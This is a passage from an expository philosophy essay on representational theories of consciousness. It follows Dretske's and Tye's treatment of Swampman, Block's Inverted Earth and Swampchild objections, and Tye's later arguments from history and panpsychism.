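A critic can also object that Swampman is like a car with a driver, not an abandoned one. If a hitchhiker found Twin-Tercel, filled the tank and began to rely on the pointer, the pointer would arguably start to represent the fuel level that same afternoon. Swampman's body relies on his visual states from the first second, since R makes him stop at a red light. Dretske can fairly answer that the hitchhiker's purposes give the gauge its function, and that we cannot assume Swampman has any purposes. But we still need some other reason to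 think that purposes require a past.

Many people will also find the analogy more convincing for the fuel gauge than for Swampman. Nobody expects a gauge to feel anything, so denying that Twin-Tercel's gauge has content doesn't conflict with any belief about what it feels. But Swampman shouts when he stubs his toe, so he seems to feel pain. Someone could agree with Dretske that neither the gauge nor Swampman's states have content, and conclude that pain must involve more than representation.

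### Must duplicates feel alike?

Even philosophers who think outside facts help determine our thoughts often make an exception for feelings. Lalor quotes Tyler Burge's suggestion that body chemistry fixes at least some aspects of mental life, which Burge says one might call "pure phenomenological feels". Ned Block, a leading critic of representationalism, thinks every materialist should accept that the qualities of experience depend on physical constitution.

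Dretske replies that this asks too much of materialism. Two physically indistinguishable pieces of paper can be photographs of different people, if those people are identical twins. Being a photograph of one twin is a physical property, but it is a relation between the paper and something outside it. Dretske thinks experiencing red is also partly a relation to things outside the body, including things in the past.

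The photographs show that materialism does not rule out Dretske's view. They do less to make the view believable, because people find it obvious that things would *look* the same to duplicates, and the two photographs look exactly alike. Dretske would answer that how things look to someone is a matter of what their experience represents, so it corresponds to what a photograph is of, not to the marks on the paper. But this answer assumes representationalism, one of the claims that the Swampman case puts in doubt.

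In the last chapter of his book, Dretske tries to explain the intuition away. According to Skokowski, Dretske argues that you need the concept of red to be aware *that* you are having an experience of red. Concepts depend on facts outside your head, as Putnam's Twin Earth suggests, so your awareness of your own experiences does too. If duplicates with different pasts had different experiences, they might therefore be unable to tell, so their not reporting a difference is poor evidence that there is none.

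This weakens one reason for thinking that duplicates feel alike, but the argument has a gap. Dretske accepts that a person can be aware of the colour red without having the concept of red, and he insists that infants and animals have experiences they cannot classify. A baby can feel pain without having the concept of pain, so the fact that concepts depend on the outside world does not show that feeling pain does. Dretske acknowledges that some people find it intolerable to conclude that Swampman feels nothing. He says that he cannot see how a plausible theory would make content depend only on a creature's current internal state, and that people must judge for themselves which view is more plausible.

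### Swampchild

Block developed the objection in his 1998 review *Is Experiencing Just Representing?*, the opening of which is reproduced on PhilPeople, an online index of philosophers and their work. He imagines that Swampman marries Swampwoman and they have a child, Swampchild. Block grants that reasonable people can disagree about whether Swampman's states have content, but he expects them to accept that Swampchild has experiences when the child speaks aloud or thinks in words.

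Unlike Swampman, Swampchild has parents, grew from an embryo, and learned to speak from the people around him. Yet it is hard to see where he would get selected functions. His parents had none to pass on, and natural selection has not favoured his kind of eye over any other, because nobody in his family did worse with different eyes. If he has none, Dretske's theory implies that he feels nothing. Since he has learned a great deal, it may also imply that he has beliefs about pain even though he has never been in pain.

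Dretske could reply that one generation is enough. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, describes an animal in which a random mutation produces a new inner state that responds to something important in the surroundings and helps the animal survive and reproduce. The state has no history of selection in that animal, but it has a very short one in the offspring, who inherited it from a parent that it helped to survive. Peters argues that teleosemantics should therefore grant content to the state in the offspring but not in the parent. By the same reasoning, Swampchild has eyes partly because his parents' eyes kept them alive long enough to have him, so his visual states have functions and he can see red.

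The reply implies that Swampchild is conscious but his parents are not. When he and his father both fall over, they cry out because of the same kinds of events in the same kinds of nerves, but only the child would be in pain. Peters raises this objection against both Dretske and Tye. If parent and offspring behave alike and only the offspring is conscious, consciousness seems to make no difference to what they do.

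Dretske could insist instead that selection requires competition between variants. He would then have to say that Swampchild and his descendants feel nothing until some descendants with worse eyes die out. It seems strange that whether someone feels pain could depend on the deaths of distant cousins.

### How do you know that you are not Swampman?

If Dretske is right, Swampman is a **philosophical zombie**, a creature physically and behaviourally just like a human being but without experiences. Macpherson thinks most philosophers would consider this enough reason to reject the theory. She also describes an objection that draws on Sydney Shoemaker's work. A zombie's inner states have the same causes and effects as ours. Ours lead us to believe that we have experiences, so the zombie's lead it to believe the same, falsely but with equal confidence. If such creatures are possible, it seems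 that you cannot know that you are not one of them.

Macpherson is not persuaded. She suggests that we may know our experiences by acquaintance, that is, directly, by having them. When you are in pain, you would then have evidence that a zombie lacks, even though the zombie has the same beliefs and says the same things.

Dretske could not easily use this reply, because he did not think that we know our experiences so directly. On his 1995 view, we learn about them by perceiving other things, as a pilot learns the plane's altitude by looking at a gauge. You look at a tomato, see that it is red, and conclude, with the help of a background belief, that you are having an experience of red. In *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?*, Dretske later conceded that this is not how you know you are conscious, and credited Andreas Kemmerling with showing him this. The tomato would be the same if you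 were a zombie, so nothing about it shows that you are aware of it.

Pain seems to be different, because nobody can have a pain without feeling it. Dretske answers by inventing the word "crock" for a rock that you see. If you were a zombie, there would be no crocks, so finding one would prove that you were conscious. But a crock looks exactly like any other rock, so you could recognise one only if you already knew that you were seeing it. Dretske thinks that pain is the awareness of a bodily condition, such as an injury, and that a zombie could have the same condition without feeling it. He asks how you know that you are feeling yours.

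Dretske accepts that you know you are conscious. He asks how you know it, and he thinks the question arises whether or not zombies are possible. Someone may have an excellent argument that zombies are impossible, but that argument is unlikely to be how they know they are conscious. If this is right, philosophers who think Swampman feels pain must answer the same question.

Dretske considers a simple answer that fits his own theory. A newly formed Swampman has no beliefs, so he cannot believe that he is conscious, and anyone who does believe it cannot be a new Swampman. Dretske doubts that this is enough. It does not rule out being a zombie that has beliefs but no experiences, as Swampman might after years of learning. He also denies that a belief amounts to knowledge just because it cannot be false. If nobody can live without a certain trace element in their blood, and you guess that yours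 contains it, your guess must be right because only the living make guesses, but it is still a guess and not knowledge.

Philosophers who think that duplicates must feel alike have one advantage over Dretske, because on their view the present state of your brain is enough for you to be in pain. Dretske's view makes your being in pain also depend on whether you had ancestors, which you could not discover by attending to the pain.

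## What does Inverted Earth show about which conditions count as optimal?

Dretske's theory ties experience to a past that Swampman does not have. A less strict theory could leave out the past and count conditions as optimal if they are normal for the creature now. Swampman's visual states would then have content once he had settled into ordinary surroundings, and he could see red like anyone else. Inverted Earth is a problem for that proposal. It is an imagined planet where everything has the complementary colour to its counterpart on Earth. The sky there is yellow and the grass is red, but a visitor from Earth wearing colour-inverting lenses notices nothing unusual.

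### A yellow sky and a pair of lenses

Gilbert Harman invented Inverted Earth in 1982 and, as Bartlett explains in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth* (2008), used it to support representationalism. He imagined someone there who wears inverting lenses and has adapted to them perfectly. When this person looks at the sky, the experience has the same physical basis as that of an ordinary person looking at the sky on Earth. Harman still held that the sky looks orange to the wearer, because he thought how things look depends partly on a person's normal surroundings.

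Ned Block turned the example against Harman in a 1990 paper. Let B be the state that blue things normally cause in a human visual system. Block's story then goes like this:

1. A woman lives an ordinary life on Earth, where the blue sky puts her into B.
2. One night, scientists drug her, insert inverting lenses, change the pigments of her body and take her to Inverted Earth. They leave her in the bed of her counterpart there.
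3. In the morning she looks at the yellow sky. The lenses cancel the inversion, so she goes into B and notices no difference.
4. She stays for decades.

Her neighbours' speech does not reveal the change, because their colour words are inverted too. In *Qualia*, his entry in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Mind*, Block notes that anyone wanting yellow paint from Inverted Earth would have to order "blue paint". He later changed the story so that the traveller knows about the move and chooses to adopt her neighbours' language, because otherwise one could object that she still means by "blue" what people on Earth mean.

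On the first morning, B presumably still represents blue, so the traveller misperceives the sky. After fifty years this is less clear. Bain (2007), in *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases*, considers a version of the tracking theory on which the relevant conditions are those statistically typical for the perceiver. The traveller's typical conditions now include the lenses, and in those conditions she is in B if and only if something yellow is in view, and because it is yellow. On this version, then, B has come to represent yellow. If representationalism is true, the sky must now look yellow to her, but she will say it looks as it always has.

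Block accepts the traveller's report that the sky looks the same to her. He concludes that the content of her experience has changed but its phenomenal character has not, so the two cannot be identical. Macpherson shows that the case also threatens the weaker claim that content determines phenomenal character. The traveller's present experience of the sky and her earlier experience of a banana on Earth both represent yellow, but if the sky still looks as it used to, what the two experiences are like is very different.

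One could defend the claim that nothing has changed by assuming that experience depends only on the brain, since B is the same state on both planets. Dretske rejects that assumption. Block says he does not need it, because he can rely on the traveller noticing no difference. People do sometimes miss large changes, but only under special conditions, such as when their attention is fixed on something else. In one experiment that Macpherson describes, about half of the viewers counting passes in a basketball film failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk across the court. Macpherson knew of no experiment in which every colour in a scene had been inverted, and found it hard to imagine that anyone would miss such a change.

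### Could her memory be wrong?

A tracking theorist can accept that the sky comes to look yellow to the traveller and explain why she doesn't notice the change. Tye and Lycan both proposed that her memories change along with her experiences. If her present surroundings help determine what her memories represent, she will eventually misremember the sky on Earth as having looked yellow. It will then match the sky she sees now, so she will notice no difference.

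Block objected that this begs the question, because it applies the disputed theory to memory. Bain thinks the tracking theorist is entitled to the reply. Block had asked how the traveller could be so wrong about her own experience if representationalism were true, and the theorist may answer by saying what would follow if it were. Block also accepts that the meanings of her words and the contents of her thoughts change on Inverted Earth, so he already has some reason to expect her memories to mislead her.

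Bain argues that she can be this wrong about how the sky used to look and still know how it looks now. She can still tell the experience of yellow from the experience of blue, since the sky looks different to her from a banana, which is blue on Inverted Earth. Her judgements about her present experience can also stay true, provided that the meanings of her colour words change as her experience does.

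Bartlett objects that the memory reply does not meet the burden of proof. Inverted Earth resembles Putnam's Twin Earth, where people use the word "water" for a different substance. Twin Earth helps to persuade readers that meaning depends on surroundings because many of them agree that the word means something different there. Harman needed readers to judge, in the same way, that the sky looks different to the traveller on Inverted Earth, but most judge that it looks the same. The memory reply gives them no reason to think that the sky comes to look yellow to her. It shows only that she would not notice *if* it did.

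Tye and Lycan offered other explanations of her failure to notice, and Bartlett finds the same gap in them. Tye pointed out that recalling a scene is more like drawing a sketch than taking out a stored photograph, so her present concepts could affect what she remembers. Lycan suggested that the change might be too gradual for human vision to detect. Both explanations depend on human limitations. Bartlett imagines surgeons improving an abductee's vision so that she detects the gradual change and remarks on it. Her remark would need a physical explanation, so something in her body must have changed. But then a philosopher who thinks that experience depends only on the body could explain her new experience by that bodily change. The tracking theorist needs a change in experience without any change in the body, and nobody could remark on such a change.

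Bartlett perhaps asks too much in requiring support independent of the theory. If the general arguments for representationalism and for tracking were strong enough, they could justify a verdict on Inverted Earth even against our first judgement. But the case would then count against the theory, whereas Harman had hoped it would be evidence for it.

### What does the sky look like halfway?

Suppose the traveller left Earth at 25. If her whole life counts towards what is typical for her, by age 50 yellow things have caused B in her about as often as blue things have. If the sky looked blue to her at first and will eventually look yellow, how does it look to her at 50?

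A sudden switch is hard to believe, since nothing special happens on any particular day. But a gradual change would have to pass through intermediate shades, and blue and yellow are opponent colours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that orange can look both reddish and yellowish, but that there are no bluish yellows, so there is no shade halfway between blue and yellow for the sky to have.

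The change could go round the hue circle, from blue through green to yellow. Speaks points out that this would refute representationalism. The sky would look green to the traveller for some years, though B had never tracked green on either planet and so could not represent it. The philosopher Bill Brewer suggested instead that colour might fade from her experience, leaving black, white and grey, and then return. This has a similar problem, because B does not track grey either.

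B might represent the sky as "blue or yellow" during the transition. Tye rejects this because the two colours are opposites, and Macpherson finds no plausible candidate for what such an experience would be like. Tye's own definition is also an obstacle, since he uses its "because" clause to exclude disjunctive contents.

Bain instead answers that there may be years when it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the sky looks blue to the traveller. This does not mean that it looks a vague or mixed colour. A man losing his hair also goes through a period when he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and we don't look for a third condition that he is definitely in. "Typical" is a vague word, so if content depends on what is typical, we should expect some vagueness in content. Bain adds that everyone who thinks the meaning of "water" changes gradually for someone who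 moves to Twin Earth faces the same problem.

The comparison is fair for meaning but harder to accept for experience. When the traveller looks up on a clear day, the sky looks some vivid way to her, and it seems that there must be a fact about whether it looks blue or yellow. Bain could say that this thought relies on our ordinary picture of experience, which a tracking theorist has already revised. But Tye was not prepared to revise it that far. According to Bartlett, Tye could not say what the traveller's experience would be like during the transition, so he gave up the view that it changes.

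### The frequent flyer

Macpherson makes the memory reply harder to believe by shortening the journey. She imagines a frequent flyer who travels constantly between the two planets and wears inverting lenses only on Inverted Earth. The flyer puts the lenses in and takes them out in grey surroundings, where they make no difference. Looking at the sky puts the flyer into B on both planets.

One option is that B represents blue on Earth and yellow on Inverted Earth, since it tracks each colour in its own setting. The sky then looks blue on Earth and yellow on Inverted Earth. The memory reply can explain why the flyer never notices only if memories switch too. Suppose the trip is very short and the flyer pictures the last sky throughout. The image would turn from blue to yellow while the flyer was attending to it, and the flyer could not notice. Tye wanted to rule this out. He allowed that we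 might miss slow changes over a long period, but not that we could miss a change within a single setting.

If the tracking theorist treats both planets as one large environment, B tracks neither blue nor yellow, because each colour is absent on half the occasions when B occurs. B would then represent no colour, and it would be unclear how the sky looked to the flyer on either planet.

Bain applies the memory reply again. To judge that the image has not changed, the flyer must compare it with a memory of how it was a moment ago, and that memory can be wrong in the same way. If the flyer makes no such comparison, there is no false judgement to explain. This reply is consistent, but it implies that someone paying full attention could be wrong about whether a mental image had changed colour in the last second. Anyone who finds that unbelievable has reason to look for conditions that keep content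 the same wherever the flyer goes.

### Keeping the content blue

On the alternative view, the sky on Inverted Earth keeps looking blue to the traveller because B keeps representing blue. She misperceives the sky on the first morning and still does fifty years later. Her experience and her memory of Earth are then both as they seem, and the view doesn't have to describe a transition in what B represents.

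Dretske gets this result directly from selected function, because moving to another planet does not change the traveller's ancestors. A theory that uses evolution only to pick out optimal conditions gives the same result, since human colour vision did not evolve behind inverting lenses. The drawback of both theories is that they deny content to Swampman, who has no evolutionary history.

In *Consciousness, Color, and Content*, Tye tried to get the same result without that drawback. His definition concerns what B would track if conditions were optimal, and he held that conditions are not optimal for a normal human wearing inverting lenses. If the traveller took her lenses out, blue things would cause B and yellow things would not, so B represents blue however long she keeps them in. Bain describes Tye's optimal conditions as, roughly, those that nothing has interfered with.

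Hagit Benbaji's *On the Asymmetry between Twin Earth and Inverted Earth* (2017) supports the judgement behind this reply by contrasting the traveller with someone newly arrived on Twin Earth. The newcomer sees the local liquid perfectly well and is mistaken only about what it is, whereas the traveller's lenses prevent her from seeing the colours of things. Benbaji finds it implausible that the passage of time alone could change that. Someone who thinks that present normal conditions fix content will answer that after fifty years the traveller sees colours *through* her lenses, as other people read through spectacles. Benbaji's contrast will not persuade that opponent, but it explains why many people would call the lenses an obstacle even after the traveller's eyes have grown used to them.

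### Forty years on

Macpherson argues that keeping the content blue leads to another kind of error. Tye and Dretske both accept that the traveller's beliefs and words change on Inverted Earth, because her surroundings and linguistic community help fix what she means. Forty years after her arrival, she means yellow by "blue".

When she arrived, she said that the sky was blue and that it looked blue to her. She was wrong about the sky but right about her experience. She still says the same things, but her word "blue" now means yellow. "The sky is blue" therefore expresses the true belief that the sky is yellow. "The sky looks blue to me" expresses the false belief that it looks yellow to her, because on this view it still looks blue. She is therefore wrong every time she considers what colour the things around her appear to be.

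Macpherson objects to the proposal that "the sky looks blue to me" means only that the speaker's experience is of the kind that blue things typically cause in her. The proposal would make the report true for the traveller on Inverted Earth, since she now uses "blue" to mean yellow. Macpherson imagines someone who moves from Earth into a room where every object changes quickly through the colours of the rainbow. A series of lenses compensates exactly, so a tomato keeps looking red. The person stays in radio contact with Earth and therefore still means red by "red". After long enough in the room, red things no longer typically cause the experience the person has when looking at the tomato. The proposal then implies that "the tomato looks red to me" is false, but the report seems correct.

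Bain would remove the mismatch by making the meaning of colour words depend on colour experience. On this view, having the concept of blue is roughly being able to recognise blue things by how they look, so what your experiences represent determines which colour you are thinking of. If the traveller's experience still represents blue, then she still means blue by "blue". She is right about how the sky looks but wrong about its colour, just as she was on the first morning. The drawback is that she and her neighbours misunderstand each other about colours for forty years without finding out.

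Macpherson recognises this way out but thinks it breaks with the tradition of Putnam and Burge. Speaks thinks this is an overstatement, because the tradition claims only that *some* contents depend on outside facts. A philosopher can accept what Putnam says about "water" and still treat "blue" differently. If so, Macpherson's objection counts against combining unchanging experiences with changing colour beliefs, but not against Tye's claim that the lenses make conditions suboptimal or Dretske's appeal to selected function.

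### Swampman makes the journey

The mixed theory that Speaks finds in Tye's 1995 book seemed to deal with both problem cases. The human traveller's experiences keep their content because her evolutionary past stays the same. Swampman, living on Earth, sees the sky as blue because blue things normally put him into B. Block replied, in the 1998 review that also introduced Swampchild, by imagining that Swampman travels to Inverted Earth.

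Suppose Swampman forms on Earth and lives there for a year. Scientists then fit him with lenses and move him to Inverted Earth, where he stays for fifty years. Because he has no ancestors to fix the content of B as blue, the mixed theory has to determine its content by what normally causes B in him now, which is yellow things. So B comes to represent yellow, and the sky must come to look yellow to him, though he notices no change. The theorist has to explain Swampman's mistake about the past and say how the sky looked to him halfway through. Tye could avoid these problems for the human traveller by appealing to selected function, but that appeal isn't available for Swampman.

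The mixed theory also has a strange consequence if a human makes the trip with Swampman. Suppose the human is the person Swampman duplicates, and the two have the same brain states throughout. Every morning, both say that the sky looks as it always did. The theory implies that both are right at first, but after fifty years only the human is right.

A defender of the theory might say that Swampman's year on Earth permanently fixes the content of B. The content would then stay the same, but it would depend on his history. His states would also lack content on the day he appeared, even though the theory includes a separate account of content for him so that he can have experiences without a past.

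In 2000, Tye answered by giving Swampman and the human the same optimal conditions. As Speaks describes them, these are lens-free viewing on Earth. If Swampman's lenses were removed, blue things would cause B in him, just as they would in his companion. So both misperceive the yellow sky as blue, and neither's experience changes. The reference to Earth matters little for the colour of the sky, because without the lenses B would track blue on either planet. This answer does not appeal to evolution, which makes it doubtful that humans need a separate, evolutionary account of their optimal conditions.

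However, this answer depends on the order of events. Swampman's eyes worked without lenses for a year before someone added them. Speaks asks what happens if the duplicate materialises on Inverted Earth with inverting lenses already in place. Suppose lightning there produces a copy of the human traveller, lenses included. Nobody fitted this duplicate with lenses, and his eyes have never worked any other way. If conditions are optimal when nothing has interfered with them, his may be optimal. In that case, B represents yellow, and the sky looks yellow to him from the start but blue to the traveller standing next to him, even though the two are alike in every molecule. Anyone who granted that Swampman has experiences on the grounds that duplicates must feel alike will find this hard to accept.

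Tye could insist that the lenses are an interference however they got there, because they are not part of the duplicate's eyes. A species that Bain describes for another purpose makes it harder to explain why they are not. Its members resemble us but evolved with corneas a millimetre thicker, and the extra layers happen to be atom-for-atom identical to inverting lenses. These layers are part of their eyes, and Bain holds that members of the species see red things as red. History easily explains how the layers differ from the traveller's lenses, which were inserted rather than inherited. That explanation does not apply to the duplicate, who neither inherited his lenses nor had them inserted.

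Tye might appeal to a present fact about the duplicate, such as that the lenses could be removed without damaging his eyes. But Block's retelling puts the inverters behind the eyes, and lightning could also produce a duplicate with lenses fused to his corneas. Asking which arrangement serves him better doesn't help either. A ripe tomato on Inverted Earth is green. With the lenses, the tomato puts him into R, the state that red things cause in people on Earth, and he picks it because he is disposed to treat R as a sign of ripeness. Without them, he would leave it on the plant. By that standard, the lenses improve his vision, and B represents yellow.

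Speaks notes that a representationalist could maintain that the content never changes, without offering a theory of content that explains why. Tye cannot do this and keep his tracking theory, because he set out to explain what makes a state represent one colour rather than another.

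## How did Tye's answer about Swampman change?

Tye at first held that Swampman has experiences, and he adjusted his theory to allow for them. He later agreed with Dretske that Swampman has none. In 2019 he gave a new argument that a creature's past matters to its experience, and in 2021 he combined the tracking theory with panpsychism. He kept his definition of content almost the same but changed his view of what makes conditions optimal.

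### Granting Swampman experiences

Tye's *Ten Problems of Consciousness* and Dretske's *Naturalizing the Mind* both came out in 1995 and both explain experience by representation, but Tye was unwilling to say that a creature without ancestors feels nothing. Macpherson's *Representational Theories of Phenomenal Character* (2000) lists Tye's book among the works that raise the worry that, if such a creature felt nothing, you could not be sure that you were conscious yourself.

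Tye's 1995 definition allowed him to avoid this result because it does not specify what makes conditions optimal. He considered the mixed theory in *Inverted earth, swampman, and representationalism* (1998). As Macpherson describes it, evolution determines what human states represent, while Swampman's states represent what they track in conditions where they help him flourish. His state R helps him stop at red lights and pick ripe tomatoes, so on this theory R represents red.

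Tye conceded that the "mixed, strong representational theory" could not account for Swampman's own journey to Inverted Earth, because Swampman could go on flourishing there while the content of his states changed.

The 1998 paper contains both the reply that the traveller's memory is at fault and the reply that the lenses interfere with the eyes. Macpherson reports that Tye found both plausible. On the second reply, Swampman's optimal conditions are those in which he flourished when he first appeared. Swampman has experiences on both replies, which differ only on how the sky looks to him after the move.

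In *Consciousness, Color, and Content* (2000), Tye chose the reply about the lenses, so he still believed that Swampman can see. Bartlett notes, however, that the book first devotes nearly twelve pages to defending the view that the traveller's experience changes.

### Which book contains the mixed theory?

Speaks finds the mixed theory in the 1995 book, while Bartlett attributes a mixture of covariation and evolutionary history to the 2000 book. The 1995 definition applies the same formula to every creature, so it is not itself mixed. The theory becomes mixed only when someone explains what "optimal" means for each kind of creature.

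In 1998, Tye set out the theory as a possible solution and then rejected it as it stood, because it let Swampman's content change whenever he flourished somewhere new. But he kept the idea that humans and Swampman meet the standard for different reasons. In a passage that Macpherson quotes, he says that the lenses stop his own eyes from working "as they were designed to do". He says only that there is "still outside interference" in the case of his swamp duplicate, whose eyes nobody and nothing designed.

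Tye had abandoned the simple mixed theory by 1998 and replaced it with a repaired version. The Swiss philosophy portal Philosophie.ch lists the 1998 paper as later reworked by Tye, and his 2000 book covers the same ground. Bartlett is therefore right to call the 2000 theory mixed, in the sense that evolution still helps to explain why the lenses are bad for humans. Speaks is also right that the human and the duplicate have the same optimal conditions in that book.

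Tye's repair let Swampman see despite having no ancestors, but it made the content of his states depend on what had happened to him since he appeared. Tye wrote that after the lenses go in, the visual system is never "restored to its initial, natural state". A system has an initial state only if it has a past, even one as short as an afternoon.

### Agreeing with Dretske

Tye announced his change of mind in an interview with Richard Marshall for the magazine *3:AM*. The interview dates from 2009 or later, because the position Tye describes as his "current view" is one he introduced in *Consciousness Revisited* (2009). On that view, the phenomenal character of an experience consists of the properties the experience represents. The interview probably came before his 2021 book, since he still explains what consciousness is by representation alone, without mentioning panpsychism.

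Speaks (2015), in *Is Phenomenal Character Out There in the World?*, quotes Tye's 2009 position that the phenomenal character of the experience of red "just is red". On this view, a red tomato in front of Swampman has that phenomenal character, as it would for anyone else. Speaks had objected that by this reasoning there should be something it is like to be his red pen. Tye answered that an experience has a phenomenal character by representing it, and the pen does not represent red. So Swampman still needs a state that represents red to experience it. Speaks concludes that Tye had changed what he called "phenomenal character" but not his theory.

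In the interview, Tye returns to Inverted Earth and describes a reply based on Dretske's theory, that evolution fixes what the human traveller's colour states represent. Like Dretske, he compares the senses to a speedometer, and he adds that its pointer would still represent speed even if someone used the instrument for another purpose.

The reply implies that Swampman has no experiences. Tye once treated this implication as a reason to look for a different theory, but he later says, "I now think that Dretske was right." He does not identify one argument that changed his mind, but he gives two reasons for finding the conclusion less shocking than it seems.

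One reason is that the conclusion applies to much more than experience. Ruth Millikan holds that Swampman does not even have eyes, because an eye is an organ that exists because it made the creature's ancestors fitter in certain ways, and the things in Swampman's face are there by chance. If seeing requires eyes, then Swampman does not see, and if walking requires legs and legs need the same kind of past, he does not walk either. Tye replies that something just like an eye can be as useful as an eye, and something just like a human can be as lovable and as worthy of moral concern as a human. Likewise, something that works just like an experience may help Swampman get around equally well without being one.

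The comparison is convincing for eyes because we mostly care about what eyes do, so it would matter little if a biologist told you that the organs in your face were not strictly eyes. With pain, we care whether anything hurts. If a dentist told you that your toothache was not strictly pain, you would want to know whether the dentist was correcting your vocabulary or denying that anything hurt. Tye must be denying that anything hurts, since he holds that Swampman has no experiences at all. The usefulness of Swampman's inner states explains how he gets around successfully, but his lack of feeling remains just as hard to believe.

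Tye's other reason is that the opposing intuition, that a duplicate must feel what the original feels, has a suspect source. He suggests that it comes from a Cartesian picture of the mind. René Descartes thought that the mind's contents do not depend on the outside world. Someone who has absorbed this picture will expect a mind to stay the same when only its past is different.

Tye admits that earlier beliefs also affect perception. Chinese speech sounds different to him than it does to a Chinese speaker, whose knowledge of the words helps divide up the stream of sound. But this example weakens his diagnosis, because that knowledge makes the speaker hear the words better. Showing that an earlier belief shaped an intuition is therefore not enough to discredit the intuition. Tye also needs a reason to think the belief is false.

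Dretske gave a similar diagnosis in 1995, and Macpherson had already raised a different difficulty for him. She points out that a person can reject the Cartesian picture and still think that Swampman is conscious. They might hold that a creature's inner make-up determines *whether* it has experiences, while its surroundings determine *which* experiences it has. Two duplicates on different planets could then see the sky as different colours, but neither could be a zombie. Many people who think Swampman is conscious may hold a view like this, and Tye's diagnosis would not apply to them.

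### People, particles and chips

Tye later offered a positive argument that the past matters, in "Homunculi Heads and Silicon Chips" (2019). The chapter appeared in a collection of essays on Ned Block's work, with replies by Block. Phillips (2020), reviewing *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, sets out the argument, which compares three imaginary cases:

- **The homunculus head.** A billion people communicate with one another, and with an artificial body, by two-way radio. Together they reproduce the pattern of causes and effects in a human mind. Block invented this case in 1978.
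- **The particle people.** Aliens far smaller than electrons build spacecraft that behave exactly like the chemical elements. You travel through their region of space, and in time your body consists largely of their craft. Block invented this case too.
- **The silicon chips.** Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, until the whole brain is silicon.

Tye holds that the homunculus head has no experiences. He compares it to a large corporation, which he thinks literally has mental states but only metaphorically has feelings. He adds that it would not be wrong to flay its artificial body while the system was running, or to dismantle the whole thing after an hour. He thinks the person goes on having experiences in the other two cases.

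Tye's verdict about the chips builds on David Chalmers's "fading qualia" argument, as Linsenmayer, Alwan and colleagues note in *Ep. 223* of their philosophy podcast. Suppose the person's experience faded as chips replaced their neurons. The chips do everything the neurons did, so the person would still sincerely report that tomatoes looked as vivid as ever. They would be reasoning perfectly but hugely mistaken about their own present experience. Tye and Chalmers both find this unbelievable, so they conclude that the experience does not fade.

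Tye then concludes that a difference in history best explains the three verdicts together. The person with the silicon brain and the person made of tiny spacecraft both began as ordinary human beings and changed bit by bit, whereas the homunculus head was never human. Functional organisation does not explain the verdicts if the homunculus head has the same organisation as the others. Being made of neurons does not explain them either, because the person with the silicon brain has no neurons left. Closer To Truth's *Tye's Contingentism* quotes him as saying that "history matters crucially to phenomenology", and that two individuals can be exactly alike inside at a given time and yet differ in what their experience is like.

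Block agrees that the homunculus head feels nothing, but for a different reason. Phillips quotes him as saying that this is "because it lacks the biological mechanisms that underlie phenomenology". This explanation doesn't depend on how the homunculus head came about. It also casts doubt on Tye's verdict about the silicon brain, since chips might lack those mechanisms too. Block complains that Tye supports that verdict at every crucial point by calling it plausible, and counts ten uses of the word and its variants.

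Block also holds that people can be hugely mistaken about their own experience. Some patients who are paralysed on one side of the body systematically deny it, which shows that people can be badly wrong about their own condition. But this is weaker evidence that the person with the chips could be wrong in the same way, because those patients have brain damage, while the chips by hypothesis leave every mental process working as before.

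Phillips objects that Tye never makes clear how closely the homunculus head resembles a brain. If it matches us only in the ways that everyday psychology describes, such as crying out when injured and avoiding what hurts, the comparison with a corporation is reasonable. But then the person with the chips, unlike the homunculus head, also matches us in all the detailed processing that a complete scientific psychology would describe. That difference could explain why only the person with the chips has experiences, without appeal to the past.

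The homunculus head might also match us in detail, with one person for each neuron and a full copy of the human visual system, as Tye's later description suggests. The difference in processing then disappears, so history becomes a better explanation. But such a system is nothing like a corporation, and it is much less obvious that it feels nothing. Phillips concludes that Tye's claim about history rests on "rather shaky foundations". Block himself said in 1978 that the example raised only a "prima facie doubt" about whether the system was conscious.

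Block thinks that scientific psychology does not explain what experience is like, so he looks to biology. Phillips replies that nothing we can now conceive of in physiology explains it either. Tye's argument would be safer if he could defend the verdict on the detailed homunculus head without relying on how strange the system seems. The strangeness may bias us against it, much as people tend to see less of a mind in members of groups they regard as alien.

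Tye says in the interview that something just like a human may deserve a place in our moral scheme, which also fits awkwardly with the moral test he uses for the homunculus head. If Swampman feels nothing, flaying him would hurt no more than flaying the homunculus head's artificial body. Tye could say that Swampman matters for reasons other than his feelings, but he would then need to explain why those reasons do not also apply to the homunculus head.

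### Whose past?

Dretske meant the evolutionary past of a creature's ancestors, whereas Tye's 2019 statement, as Closer To Truth quotes it, is about "what was going on in the individual in the past". After forty years of walking and talking, Swampman has a long individual past but still no ancestors. He may by then have experiences if an individual past is enough, but he never will if experience requires selected function.

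A newborn baby, by contrast, has many ancestors but almost no past of her own. Her first experience cannot depend on earlier ones, so past experiences cannot be a general requirement for having an experience. Tye must therefore say what else in the past counts.

Tye could appeal to both evolutionary history and individual history. The baby has experiences because her brain belongs to a line that natural selection shaped. The person with the silicon brain keeps having experiences because the chips took over the work of such a brain one by one. Neither the homunculus head nor Swampman ever had such a brain. This reading fits what Tye told Marshall and his view that the chip case makes most sense if we think of experiences as representations.

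But the chip argument does not by itself establish the combined view. It compares people who used to be ordinary humans with a system that never was. Ordinary humans have both an evolutionary history and an individual one, so the comparison does not show which of the two matters. Dretske's theory also does not clearly imply Tye's verdict on the chips. Engineers gave each chip its function, and Dretske classed functions that come from makers and users as conventional, not natural. To reach Tye's verdict, he would have to add that a chip can inherit the natural function of the neuron it replaces.

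### What the 2021 book keeps

Tye next changed his view for reasons unrelated to Swampman. In *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021), he argues that consciousness has no borderline cases. His later essay on panpsychism gives the example of a dentist who starts drilling before the anaesthetic has fully worked. You may be unable to say whether you feel pain or only pressure, but you are certainly feeling *something*. The physical processes that might explain consciousness, however, do have borderline cases. For instance, if consciousness were a brain rhythm of about forty cycles per second, there would be no exact point at which a rhythm became too slow to count.

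Tye's solution is that the basic constituents of matter are already conscious. Mendelovici and Bourget (2023), in their review of Tye's book, *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, explain that this basic consciousness has no particular character. There is something it is like to be an electron, but nothing *in particular* that it is like. Tye writes "consciousness" with an asterisk to distinguish this kind from ours.

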